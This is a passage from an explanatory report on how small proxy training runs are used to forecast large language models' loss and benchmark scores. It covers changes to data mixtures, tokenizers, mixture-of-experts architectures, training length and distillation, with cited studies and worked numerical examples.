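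Li and colleagues found signs of this in practice. They trained models of three sizes on a fixed mixture of mathematics and knowledge text. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from the small model to the medium one. For knowledge text the ratio was 4.3, so a larger part of the improvement came between the medium and large models. Their fitted law accordingly gives knowledge text a growing share of the mixture as models get larger, and gives code and mathematics less.

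They then tested the law on a mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion total parameters, of which 1.2 billion were active. The largest model used to fit the law had 7 billion total parameters, of which 150 million were active. The mixture chosen using the law had a weighted average score of 53.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for a mixture chosen on small models without regard to size. A mixture chosen using an earlier law, from "Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures", scored 52.6%.

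Some individual benchmarks moved much more than the average. Across the five mixtures that the researchers tried on the large model, MMLU scores varied only between 56.6% and 57.9%. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, ranged from 32.5% to 39.9%, and scores on HumanEval, a programming test, from 35.3% to 45.1%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance could account for several points of its range. Still, switching between these mixtures could have thrown off a HumanEval forecast by up to ten points, compared with little more than one for MMLU.

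The experiment covers only part of the problem. The researchers varied the mixture during a final phase of 20 billion tokens, after ordinary pretraining, and fitted the law to mixtures that raised or lowered one kind of text at a time by 20%. Switching data late in a run may have a different effect from changing it throughout.

### How small runs can misrank datasets

Even when one of two datasets is better at every scale, small runs can rank them wrongly because of how a developer trains the small models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that researchers usually train every proxy model with identical settings to keep the comparison fair. But each dataset has its own best settings, and the team that trains the frontier model will tune the settings to the chosen dataset. The developer therefore needs to know which dataset will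 be best after that tuning.

In one test, researchers trained 125-million-parameter models on a filtered web dataset called DCLM and on a version of it with repeated text removed more strictly. At a lower learning rate, the original dataset gave better results. At a slightly higher rate, also a typical choice, the stricter version did better on both loss and average accuracy across five benchmarks.

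The researchers then compared 23 data recipes that differed in their sources, filters and removal of duplicates. They ranked the recipes with small proxy models and checked the rankings against larger models tuned separately for each recipe. They measured agreement with the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they're unrelated. The correlation was below 0.75 when the proxies used standard learning rates. When the proxies' learning rate was below 10^-4, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of proxy model.

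The proposed remedy is therefore to train the proxies with a very small learning rate, roughly 10^-5 to 10^-6, instead of the 3 × 10^-4 usual for a 125-million-parameter model. At these lower rates, rankings from a 125-million-parameter proxy had a correlation above 0.95 with those from tuned 1-billion-parameter models.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. The change in loss on the test text is approximately

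−η·(g_test · g_train) + (η²/2)·(g_train · H·g_train)

Here η is the learning rate, g_train is the gradient on the training data (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), g_test is the gradient on the test text, and H describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term measures how much learning from the training data reduces the loss on the test text. The second term is a side effect of taking a large step. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so at ordinary rates the second term can be large enough to reverse a ranking. At a very small rate, the first term dominates. The researchers prove that small learning rates preserve the ranking for a simple type of model, but for real language models the evidence is experimental.

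Proxies with standard learning rates could rank recipes so poorly that a team taking only the top few forward to the large model ended up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best recipe's. By comparison, doubling compute efficiency in the previous section's invented example lowered loss by only about 0.02 nats. But the target models in these experiments had at most 1 billion parameters, and every model saw its training text only once, so the remedy remains untested at frontier scale and on repeated data.

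### Evidence that data effects carry over

Other experiments found that small models are a good guide to the effects of data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained small and large models on ten different training distributions. Six were single sources such as Wikipedia, and four were selected by automatic methods. They then compared the small and large models' losses on six test sets.

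A proxy model with 57 million parameters generally gave losses that correlated closely with those of a 760-million-parameter model, while using 175 times less compute. The correlation was high even on some tests where the proxy did no better than guessing. It weakened only for the smallest proxies, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute, and only on two of the six test sets, the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA.

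This result can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues'. Training only on Wikipedia produces a very different model from training on a broad web collection, so a proxy can distinguish the two even if its learning rate is poorly chosen. Many of the 23 recipes in the other study were close variants of each other, and a small disturbance can change their ranking. A frontier developer choosing between two versions of a filter faces this harder kind of comparison.

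It's also unclear how far the result extends to larger scales. Llama 3 used about 3,800 times the compute of its largest proxy budget, a far wider gap than the one at which correlations began to weaken in this study. But Meta's proxies included models with up to 16 billion parameters, and the failures in this study may be due more to how little a 40-million-parameter model can learn than to the compute ratio. Khaddaj and colleagues' reference model had 760 million parameters, so they could not separate these explanations.

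DataDecide, a collection of models with up to 1 billion parameters that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025, lets researchers test directly whether small experiments select the best data for larger models. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that data mixtures chosen on small models may not transfer well to larger ones. But Wang and colleagues object that DataDecide uses the same training configuration for every dataset, so conclusions drawn from it may depend on that configuration.

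There's a different kind of reassurance in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Apple, predict accuracy directly from compute, without an intermediate loss:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. Their main training mixture was mostly DCLM text, with 15% code and 10% mathematics. They also trained models on C4 and report that their findings hold on both datasets. Their results are more encouraging than Lourie and colleagues' count of 18 tasks in 46, but they cover only 12 popular benchmarks.

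A formula can fit two datasets without giving the same forecast for both. The researchers estimate the constants A and α for each benchmark, and a new dataset generally needs new estimates. C4 contains little code, for example, so there's no reason to expect a model trained on it to match the programming scores of a model trained on the main mixture. Suppose the old constants predict an accuracy of 40% for the target, and the new data lowers A by 20% without changing α. The target would then score 48%, so the forecast would be 8 points too low even though the formula fit both datasets perfectly.

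### Choosing data and forecasting a score

Most of the encouraging results concern ranking datasets, which is easier than predicting the performance of a model trained on one of them. A developer choosing between two datasets only needs to know which will give the better model, so an error that affects both equally does not matter. If a scaling law predicts a loss 0.03 nats too high for each dataset, both forecasts are wrong, but the developer will still choose the better dataset.

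Suppose a developer's current dataset would give the target a loss of 2.30, and small runs correctly show that a new dataset is better. That ranking would be correct whether the new dataset lowered the target's loss to 2.29 or to 2.20, but under the invented loss-to-task link from the first section, those two losses correspond to accuracies of about 64% and 80%.

The high correlations that Khaddaj and colleagues measured have the same limitation. If the losses of small and large models lie on a straight line, a forecaster needs the slope and position of that line to predict a large model's loss, and estimating them requires some large models. The very small learning rate that Wang and colleagues recommend can help proxies rank datasets correctly, but a proxy trained with it learns much less than it could, so its loss is useless as a point on the scaling curve. A developer who selects data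 by this method needs separate, properly tuned proxy runs on the chosen data to forecast the target model's performance.

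## How much do a new tokenizer or a new architecture matter?

A developer can change the tokenizer, architecture or optimizer while keeping the training data fixed. These changes mainly affect the first step of a forecast, which predicts loss from compute. They seem to affect the relationship between loss and task performance much less, although most of the evidence comes from small dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

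### Converting a loss from one tokenizer to another

Comparing losses per token can be misleading when models use different tokenizers. On English text, Llama 2's tokenizer averages 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3's averages 3.94. Suppose a model with the Llama 2 tokenizer has a loss of 2.00 nats per token, which is 2.00 / 3.17 = 0.631 nats per character. A model that predicts the same text equally well with the Llama 3 tokenizer has the same loss per character, but its loss per token is 0.631 × 3.94 = 2.49 nats.

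The two models are equally good, but their losses per token differ by 0.49. A forecaster who used the loss-to-task link from the earlier worked example would predict 96% accuracy for one model and 35% for the other.

Bits per byte removes this error. The probability a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens, so the penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the text's probability. A tokenizer with longer tokens divides this total among fewer tokens, but the number of bytes in the text stays the same. The conversion is

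bits per byte = (nats per token) / (0.693 × bytes per token)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Nearly every character of English takes one byte, so both models in the example come out at about 0.91 bits per byte.

The forecaster has to measure bytes per token on the same text as the loss. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) compares the tokenizer of Trinity Large, an open model, with several others. Trinity's tokenizer averages 4.84 bytes per token on English web pages and 3.98 on French ones, while Llama 3's averages 4.73 and 3.49. A loss of 2.00 nats per token with Llama 3's tokenizer is therefore equivalent to 2.05 with Trinity's on the English text and 2.28 on the French.

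Bits per byte also isn't a valid way to compare performance across languages. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.960 bits per byte for English models and 0.337 for Hindi models trained with the same compute budget. Hindi needs about 2.6 times as many bytes as English to express the same content, so each byte is easier to predict.

### What the conversion leaves out

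Converting the units makes two losses comparable, but the two tokenizers may still follow different scaling laws. Since C ≈ 6ND, compute and model size determine the number of training tokens, and the tokenizer determines how much text those tokens contain. Going from 3.17 to 3.94 characters per token lets a model of the same size train on 24% more text for the same compute.

The amount of text per token can change even if the tokenizer stays the same. Trinity's tokenizer averages 4.84 bytes per token on English web pages but 3.67 on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions to problems. A developer who replaces web pages with the same number of tokens of reasoning traces trains the model on 24% less text.

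Limisiewicz and colleagues studied the effect of token length by training about 1,300 models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Most used an architecture that groups bytes into tokens inside the model, which let the researchers set the average token length without changing the vocabulary. The rest used ordinary tokenizers. For English, the best use of compute was to train on about 60 bytes of text per parameter, almost regardless of token length.

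The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter therefore applies only to certain tokenizers. Sixty bytes per parameter is about 19 tokens per parameter with a tokenizer that averages 3.17 bytes per token, and 15 with one that averages 3.94. A developer who switches to longer tokens but keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed trains the model on more text per parameter than the proxy runs used. The researchers recommend matching bytes per parameter instead.

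They also found that the best token length depends on scale. The table gives the lowest loss, in bits per byte, for three tokenizers: Llama 3's with 90% of its vocabulary disabled, which makes tokens shorter; the full Llama 3 tokenizer; and SuperBPE, which allows a token to span several words.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reduced Llama 3 (3.71 bytes per token) | Full Llama 3 (4.57) | SuperBPE (6.16) |
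|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0819 | 1.0635 | 1.0682 |
| 10^20 | 0.9554 | 0.9461 | 0.9532 |
| 10^21 | 0.8665 | 0.8659 | 0.8763 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 0.8466 | 0.8479 | 0.8582 |

Interpolating between the published losses gives rough compute multipliers. At 10^19 FLOP, the full tokenizer had a multiplier of about 1.3 over the reduced one, but this advantage was gone by 2 × 10^21. The full tokenizer's multiplier over SuperBPE grew from about 1.1 at 10^19 to 1.5 at 10^21.

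The reduced tokenizer's final lead is only 0.0013 bits per byte, and the researchers base their claim on the fitted trend rather than on that lead. They also used one learning rate for every run, so some of the trend could come from tuning. The trend also can't continue indefinitely. For ordinary tokenizers, their fit gives an optimal length of 1577/C^0.129 bytes per token, which is 4.1 at 10^20 FLOP but only about one at 10^25. At one byte per token, English is split into single characters, which gave by far the highest losses in their experiments.

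Vocabulary size has a separate effect, because the model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. If a developer expands the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, a 400-million-parameter proxy that uses 1,000 numbers per token gains 96 million parameters, or 24%. A 400-billion-parameter target that uses 16,000 numbers per token gains 1.5 billion, or 0.4%. Many models store a second table for their output, which doubles the added parameters in both cases. Small runs therefore make a large vocabulary look like a bigger addition, relative to model size, than it will be for the target.

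In 2024, Tao and colleagues derived a scaling law for vocabulary size and argued that larger models should have larger vocabularies. Limisiewicz and colleagues found instead that the benefits of a larger vocabulary diminish with scale. But their model with the reduced tokenizer kept the full vocabulary tables and used as much compute on them, so the comparison measures the effect of token length, not the savings from a smaller vocabulary.

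Finally, some tasks depend on where the tokenizer divides the text. Trinity's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567. Each full group then has a consistent place value, such as thousands, whereas splitting from the left would give 123, 456 and 7. Sirovatka and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that this alignment materially improves arithmetic. Since numbers make up a small part of most text, such a change could raise an arithmetic score while barely affecting the average loss, which would shift the link between loss and score used in a forecast.

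It's less clear whether longer tokens change the relationship between bits per byte and scores on ordinary tasks. Limisiewicz and colleagues note that SuperBPE's developers found better task scores with longer tokens even when bits per byte got worse. The Trinity team's version of SuperBPE used about 29% fewer tokens on English text, but the team could not reproduce the improvement in task scores at its experimental scale and kept a standard tokenizer.

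### Mixture-of-experts models

In each layer of a dense transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block, which holds many of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Many designs also include a shared expert that processes every token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token.

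A scaling law for dense models uses the parameter count N to represent both how much a model can learn and how much compute each token takes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameters largely determine the compute per token, but the inactive ones also help the model learn. Suppose such a model has 13 billion active parameters and 400 billion in total. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for dense models (A = 406.4 and a = 0.34), the model-size term A/N^a is 0.15 nats using the active count and 0.05 using the total. Choosing the wrong count could therefore cause an error of up to 0.10 nats, and there's no reason to expect either count to be right.

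Researchers have proposed several laws to replace the dense one. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses five factors, including the number of active experts and the proportion of shared ones, because their effects on loss depend on each other and don't always go in one direction. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, took a more convenient approach for forecasting and fitted the compute multiplier over a dense model directly. They trained over 300 models, with up to 28 billion parameters, and obtained a law that is approximately

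m = (r + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761·log₁₀C − 0.117·log₂g + 0.0167·(log₂g)²)

Here m is the multiplier, r is the fraction of experts active for each token, and C is training compute. The granularity, g, is twice the model's width divided by an expert's width, so a higher g means smaller experts. The logarithm bases are the ones that reproduce the published results. For a sparse model, the expression in parentheses is far below one, so a more negative exponent gives a larger multiplier. The term −0.0761·log₁₀C therefore makes the multiplier grow with compute.

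For a model with 3.1% of its experts active and a granularity of 12, the law gives a multiplier of 4.5 at 10^20 FLOP, 7.2 at 10^22 and 11.5 at 10^24. The researchers fitted it to runs of up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so the last two figures are extrapolations.

They checked the multiplier at around 10^22 FLOP with two larger models, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much compute. Their final losses were within about 0.01 nats of each other. This supports the predicted multiplier only roughly, because in the earlier worked example a gap of 0.01 nats at this scale is equivalent to about 30% more compute.

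In 2022, Clark and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about scale, finding that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models diminishes beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a fixed amount of training data. In their fits, the best mixture-of-experts model at 10^22 FLOP trains on about 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense model, so giving both the same amount of data would undertrain the mixture-of-experts model. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), which treats the number of training tokens as a variable, also shows that the compute savings grow with model size and the number of experts.

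The recent evidence therefore favors a growing multiplier, though its rate of growth is uncertain. Tian and colleagues assume that loss follows a power law with no floor, and the choice of floor can strongly affect how a multiplier extrapolates. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants, not its exponents. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes that most studies keep the rest of the architecture fixed, so their laws may not hold for a model that also changes its attention layers.

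Whether the multiplier stays constant or grows with compute can matter as much as a recipe change. In the worked example, the forecast for a dense model at 10^24 FLOP is a loss of 2.33 and an accuracy of 57%. If the developer switches to a mixture-of-experts model and applies the multiplier of 4.5 measured at 10^20 FLOP, the accuracy forecast rises to 65%. If the multiplier actually grows to 11.5, the model scores 70%.

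Switching from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model also requires new rules for choosing training settings. Tian and colleagues found that, at large compute budgets, mixture-of-experts models do best with much larger batches (the amount of text processed per training step) and slightly lower learning rates than dense models. They attribute this to each expert receiving only some of the tokens in a batch.

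### Starting from a dense model

Instead of training a mixture-of-experts model from scratch, a developer can convert a trained dense model into one, which is called upcycling. The developer copies each feed-forward block to create the experts, adds an untrained router and continues training. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that the loss follows

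L = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃·log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ is the number used after the conversion, and the other letters are fitted constants. Training the dense model on more tokens gives the converted model a lower starting loss, but because α₃ is positive, it also makes the loss fall more slowly afterward. The researchers suggest that experts copied from a well-trained model have difficulty becoming different from one another.

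Upcycling therefore helps only if the later training is short. For a dense model with 1 billion parameters, they estimate that training from scratch becomes more efficient beyond about 4 billion additional tokens. Their models had at most 7 billion total parameters. Frontier runs use trillions of tokens, so a gain from upcycling in a short proxy run could easily become a loss in the target run. A curve fitted to models trained from scratch also has no term for D₁.

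### Do gains from small models persist?

Developers of new optimizers usually compare them with AdamW, the long-standing default. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 optimizers and found that carefully tuning every one, including AdamW, eliminated most of the claimed advantages. Even the best alternatives had a speedup of only 1.1x over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested, and the speedup shrank as models grew.

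In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), optimizers that use only the sign of each update could beat AdamW in small models with large batches, but this gain also disappeared in models with up to 720 million parameters. Two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, still performed well at that size.

Developers of new optimizers have reported more favorable results. *Adaptive Memory Momentum via a Model-Based Framework for Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) reports a speedup that rises from 1.11 at 20 million parameters to 1.54 at 1 billion, although most of the increase comes before 100 million. *GradPower* (2025) finds a consistent improvement over AdamW from 66 million to 2 billion parameters. Independent comparisons deserve more weight, because a new method's developers have more reason to tune it than its rival. But none of these studies tested models larger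 than 2 billion parameters.

The disagreement matters less for forecasting than it seems. In the worked example, a speedup of 1.1 lowers the target's loss by 0.003 nats, and one of 1.54 lowers it by 0.013. An optimizer could have a larger effect if it changed the scaling exponent. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.021 for AdamW and 0.005 for plain stochastic gradient descent, a much simpler optimizer. But the experiment used only five very small models, and hardly anyone would train a frontier model with plain stochastic gradient descent.

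Poor tuning can also explain why some architectural gains fail to persist at larger scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many random combinations of training settings on models of different sizes. Only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 combinations per size, they couldn't detect a scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. If a developer tunes a new design more thoroughly than the old one, its advantage will look too large in small models and shrink in larger ones, where the settings matter less.

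Even thorough tuning doesn't always settle which design will be better at scale. The same researchers compared two placements of normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. Developers now generally put these layers before each block instead of after it. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. The newer placement was better throughout the tested range. It stayed ahead in extrapolations that assumed both designs had the same loss floor, but the older placement eventually overtook it when each design was given its own floor. Both fits predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so the data could not distinguish between them.

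Some architectural changes, like the parameter sharing that Chen and colleagues measured, aren't mainly meant to lower the loss. Three out of every four attention layers in Trinity Large are limited to nearby text, mainly to reduce the compute needed to run the model on long documents and to help it use them well. The model also has a gate on each attention layer's output, partly because it appears to make training more stable.

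### Does the old link still hold?

Experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that, when the data stays fixed, a new tokenizer or architecture usually changes only the first step of a forecast, from compute to loss. Either change barely moved the curve relating general loss to benchmark loss. A forecaster would then need a new fit from compute to loss but could keep the old curve, provided that it measures loss in bits per byte.

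Changing the architecture had a small effect compared with changing the training data. The researchers compared Llama models with Mamba models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. For models with about 420 million parameters, the average loss on benchmark answers differed by 0.03 when both were trained on C4, 0.02 on the Pile and 0.16 on FineWeb-Edu. In the FineWeb-Edu comparison, the Mamba model had the lower answer loss even though its general loss was slightly higher. Changing a Llama model's training data from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raised its average answer loss by 0.74.

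The experiments also covered a narrower range of changes than the conclusion might suggest. The tokenizers were all of the same general type, with vocabularies of about 50,000 or 128,000 tokens. Runs with Adam, the only other optimizer, mostly failed to converge, so the optimizer results cover different settings of AdamW. One group of outside models didn't follow the usual curves, possibly because they used the same embeddings for input and output tokens. The researchers also cite a 2024 study in which gradually adding layers during training changed how loss translated into accuracy. Chen and colleagues' design with a growing compute multiplier uses a similar technique, so a developer adopting it might need a new mapping from loss to accuracy as well as a new scaling law.

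The three architectures they name, GPT, Llama and Mamba, don't use experts. Lourie and colleagues also found that models with equal loss had similar accuracy wherever the normalization layers were, but these were small dense models too. Tian and colleagues tested sparsity more directly by training a dense model and a sparse model on the same trillion tokens. The two models had nearly equal losses and scored within three points of each other on 26 of 34 benchmarks. The sparse model's overall average was 1.5 points higher.

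A few of the differences were much larger. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 48.0% and the sparse model 35.7%. BBH has thousands of questions, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain a 12-point gap. On HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, the sparse model led 51.8% to 35.4%. This result is hard to interpret, because HumanEval-Plus uses the same problems as HumanEval with stricter checks, yet both models scored higher on it than on HumanEval. The two tests probably used different prompts or formats.

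Tian and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Abnar and colleagues that, on certain tasks, loss relates to performance differently in dense and mixture-of-experts models. A loss-to-performance relationship fitted on dense models may therefore predict a mixture-of-experts model's average score fairly well but be more than ten points off on a particular reasoning benchmark. It is uncertain how large these errors become at frontier scale, because the mixture-of-experts model in this comparison had only 0.85 billion active parameters, about one-fifteenth as many as Trinity Large.

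## What do longer training, distillation and later training stages change?

A developer can keep the data, tokenizer and architecture of the proxy runs and still change the recipe by training the model for longer, distilling it from a teacher model or adding stages after pretraining. These changes also make training compute a weaker measure of scale, because it predicts loss well only if developers always use it in the same way.

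### Why developers train small models for longer

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' work, gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterward. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, so halving the model's size halves that compute. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on much more text, which is called over-training, and accept a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta trained on 290 tokens per parameter.

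The case for over-training is stronger when a model answers each question many times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best model under two fixed budgets, one for training and one for running the model. They counted a question as solved if any of the model's answers was correct. A model with 1 billion parameters can generate 70 answers with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for one. Across eight tasks, the best models were much smaller than the usual rule recommends and trained on far more tokens per parameter. This remained true after fine-tuning, although over-trained models were harder to fine-tune. All the models tested had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and extra attempts help users only if they can recognize a correct answer.

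### Why proxy runs need more than one ratio

A developer who plans an over-trained target needs to know the separate effects of model size and training tokens. Proxy runs that all use the same number of tokens per parameter can't provide this. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why by substituting D = kN into the scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where k is the fixed ratio:

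L = E + A/N^a + (B/k^b)/N^b

If the exponents a and b are equal, the two shrinking terms merge:

L = E + (A + B/k^a)/N^a

The proxy runs then determine only the sum A + B/k^a, so any A and B that give the same sum fit equally well. In practice, the exponents are usually close but not equal (Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.34 and 0.28), so the data contain some information about A and B separately, but very little.

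In an invented example, both exponents are 0.3 and all the proxy runs use 20 tokens per parameter. Two laws, the first with A = 400 and B = 400 and the second with A = 481 and B = 200, give practically identical losses for every proxy run. For a model with 7 billion parameters, both predict an excess loss of 0.63 nats at 20 tokens per parameter. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first predicts 0.54 nats and the second 0.58. On the steepest part of the loss-to-task link from the earlier worked example, this difference corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy.

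Kricheli and colleagues tested how the range of token-to-parameter ratios in small runs affects forecasts, using models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and another covered a much wider range by combining ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. The narrow set gave a closer fit to its own runs, but the wide set predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons and reduced the typical error from 0.237 to 0.156. A close fit to small runs is therefore not good evidence that a forecast will hold at another ratio.

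The two sets could also lead to very different recommendations. On Wikipedia text, the fit to the narrow set implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use 2.3 times as many parameters, while the fit to the wide set implied 4.8 times as many. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the fit to the wide set put the loss floor at zero.

The algebra applies to models of any size, but the practical benefit of a wider design is less certain for large ones. In a reanalysis of ten public collections of training runs, sets with wider coverage did better than equally large, narrower sets in only about half of the comparisons. Widening the design is still easy, though. A developer with 20 proxy runs could train half of them at 20 tokens per parameter and half at 400.

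### Forecasting a longer run

Gadre and colleagues showed in 2024 that small runs could predict the loss of heavily over-trained models. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three web datasets and at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They assumed that the exponents for model size and training tokens were equal and rewrote the scaling law in terms of compute, C, and tokens per parameter, M:

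L = E + (p·M^α + q·M^(−α))·C^(−α)

p and q are fitted constants. As M grows, the p term rises because the model is smaller for the same compute, and the q term falls because the model trains on more text. Training length changes the coefficient but not the exponent, so on this account over-training has the same effect as multiplying compute by a constant below one.

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents imply that excess loss falls with compute at an exponent α of about 0.15. A model trained at ten times the best ratio of tokens to parameters then has about 6% more excess loss than the best model for the same compute. A compute-optimal run could match its loss with about two-thirds of the compute. At 32 times the best ratio, a compute-optimal run would need only about 42% of the compute. A forecast that ignores this change in ratio will be too optimistic.

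The fit needed only five small runs. Four had 20 tokens per parameter, and one, with 11 million parameters, had 320. Without that last run, the data couldn't have separated p from q. The researchers used the fit to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. The forecast was within 0.7% of the measured loss, although the five small runs together used 300 times less compute than the large one. For a loss of 2.3 nats, an error of 0.7% is about 0.016 nats.

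Predicting benchmark scores required more compute. After adding a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the proxy runs, the researchers predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within 0.05% of its value. Without the added model, the forecast was off by 10.6%, so the 0.05% result was probably partly luck. Forecasts for individual tasks could also be much less accurate than the average. The forecast of the same 6.9-billion-parameter model's error rate on HellaSwag was off by 26%, and for the model trained on C4 it was off by 80%. Lourie and colleagues used these models in the reanalysis described earlier.

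In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues also published a version of their accuracy law that covers different ratios of tokens to parameters:

−log(Q) = A/N^a + B/D^b

Q is the same adjusted accuracy as before. The law has no floor because the researchers assume that a perfect model would answer every question correctly. They fitted it to models trained at several ratios of tokens to parameters, holding back every run above 6 × 10^21 FLOP and every run at the highest ratio, 160. The average error on the held-back runs was 1.8 percentage points, or 6.4% of the score. The compute-only version at a fixed ratio had an average error of 2.0 points when extrapolated to up to 6.7 times the compute. Its largest error was 5.6 points, on the mathematics test GSM8K.

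Given these results, training length is one of the easier recipe changes to handle, as long as the proxy runs cover more than one ratio and the target's ratio isn't far beyond theirs. But the tests held most of the recipe fixed, which often isn't possible in a much longer run.

### Repeated text and the learning-rate schedule

One reason is that the developer may run out of fresh text and have to repeat some of it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much repeated text is worth by training models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They replaced the number of training tokens in the scaling law with an effective number:

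D_eff = D·[1 + R·(1 − e^(−r/R))]

D is the number of fresh tokens and r is the number of extra passes through them. R is the most that repetition can ever add, expressed as a multiple of D. An earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues treated R as a constant. Qin and colleagues found that it falls as models grow and as the number of fresh tokens per parameter rises:

R = K·(D/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41)

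With the fitted K of about 56,000, three extra passes are equivalent to about 2.1 passes through fresh text for a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they are equivalent to about 1.3 passes at the same ratio and only about 0.55 at 200 fresh tokens per parameter. The estimates for the larger model are extrapolations, and the exponents have wide error ranges, but they suggest that small runs can make repetition look more useful than it would be in a larger run, even if the developer repeats the text equally often in both.

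A longer run also needs a new learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the rate during training, and the loss drops as the rate falls. A checkpoint from halfway through a run therefore has a higher loss than a model trained to finish at that point. If a forecaster treats such checkpoints as finished short runs, the fitted curve overstates the benefit of more tokens. Developers can get comparable results at several lengths with less compute by keeping the rate constant until a brief final decline, but switching to this schedule after the proxy runs is itself a recipe change.

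Kricheli and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the best batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) follow power laws in tokens per parameter. They also cite a 2024 reanalysis that attributes the disagreement between "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" and Hoffmann and colleagues to differences in how the two studies counted the last layer's compute, raised the learning rate at the start of training and tuned models of different sizes. When all the runs have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, small details like these can substantially change the fitted coefficients.

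### Distillation

In distillation, a teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training pushes the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Ordinary training rewards only "Canberra." A teacher might give "Canberra" 80%, "Sydney" 15% and "banana" almost nothing, so the student also learns that "Sydney" is more plausible than "banana." Researchers disagree about why distillation works, but one common explanation is that the student gets more information from each token.

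A student model's training compute doesn't account for what its teacher contributed. Two students with the same size and number of training tokens use the same training compute but can reach different losses if they had different teachers. A scaling law based only on compute predicts the same loss for both, and there's no reason to expect that prediction to be right for either.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, replaced the ordinary law with one that includes the teacher. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted

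L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d₁·L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁·f₁) · (A/N_S^a + B/D_S^b)^g

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The last factor resembles an ordinary scaling law and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer. The two factors before it describe how hard the teacher is to imitate.

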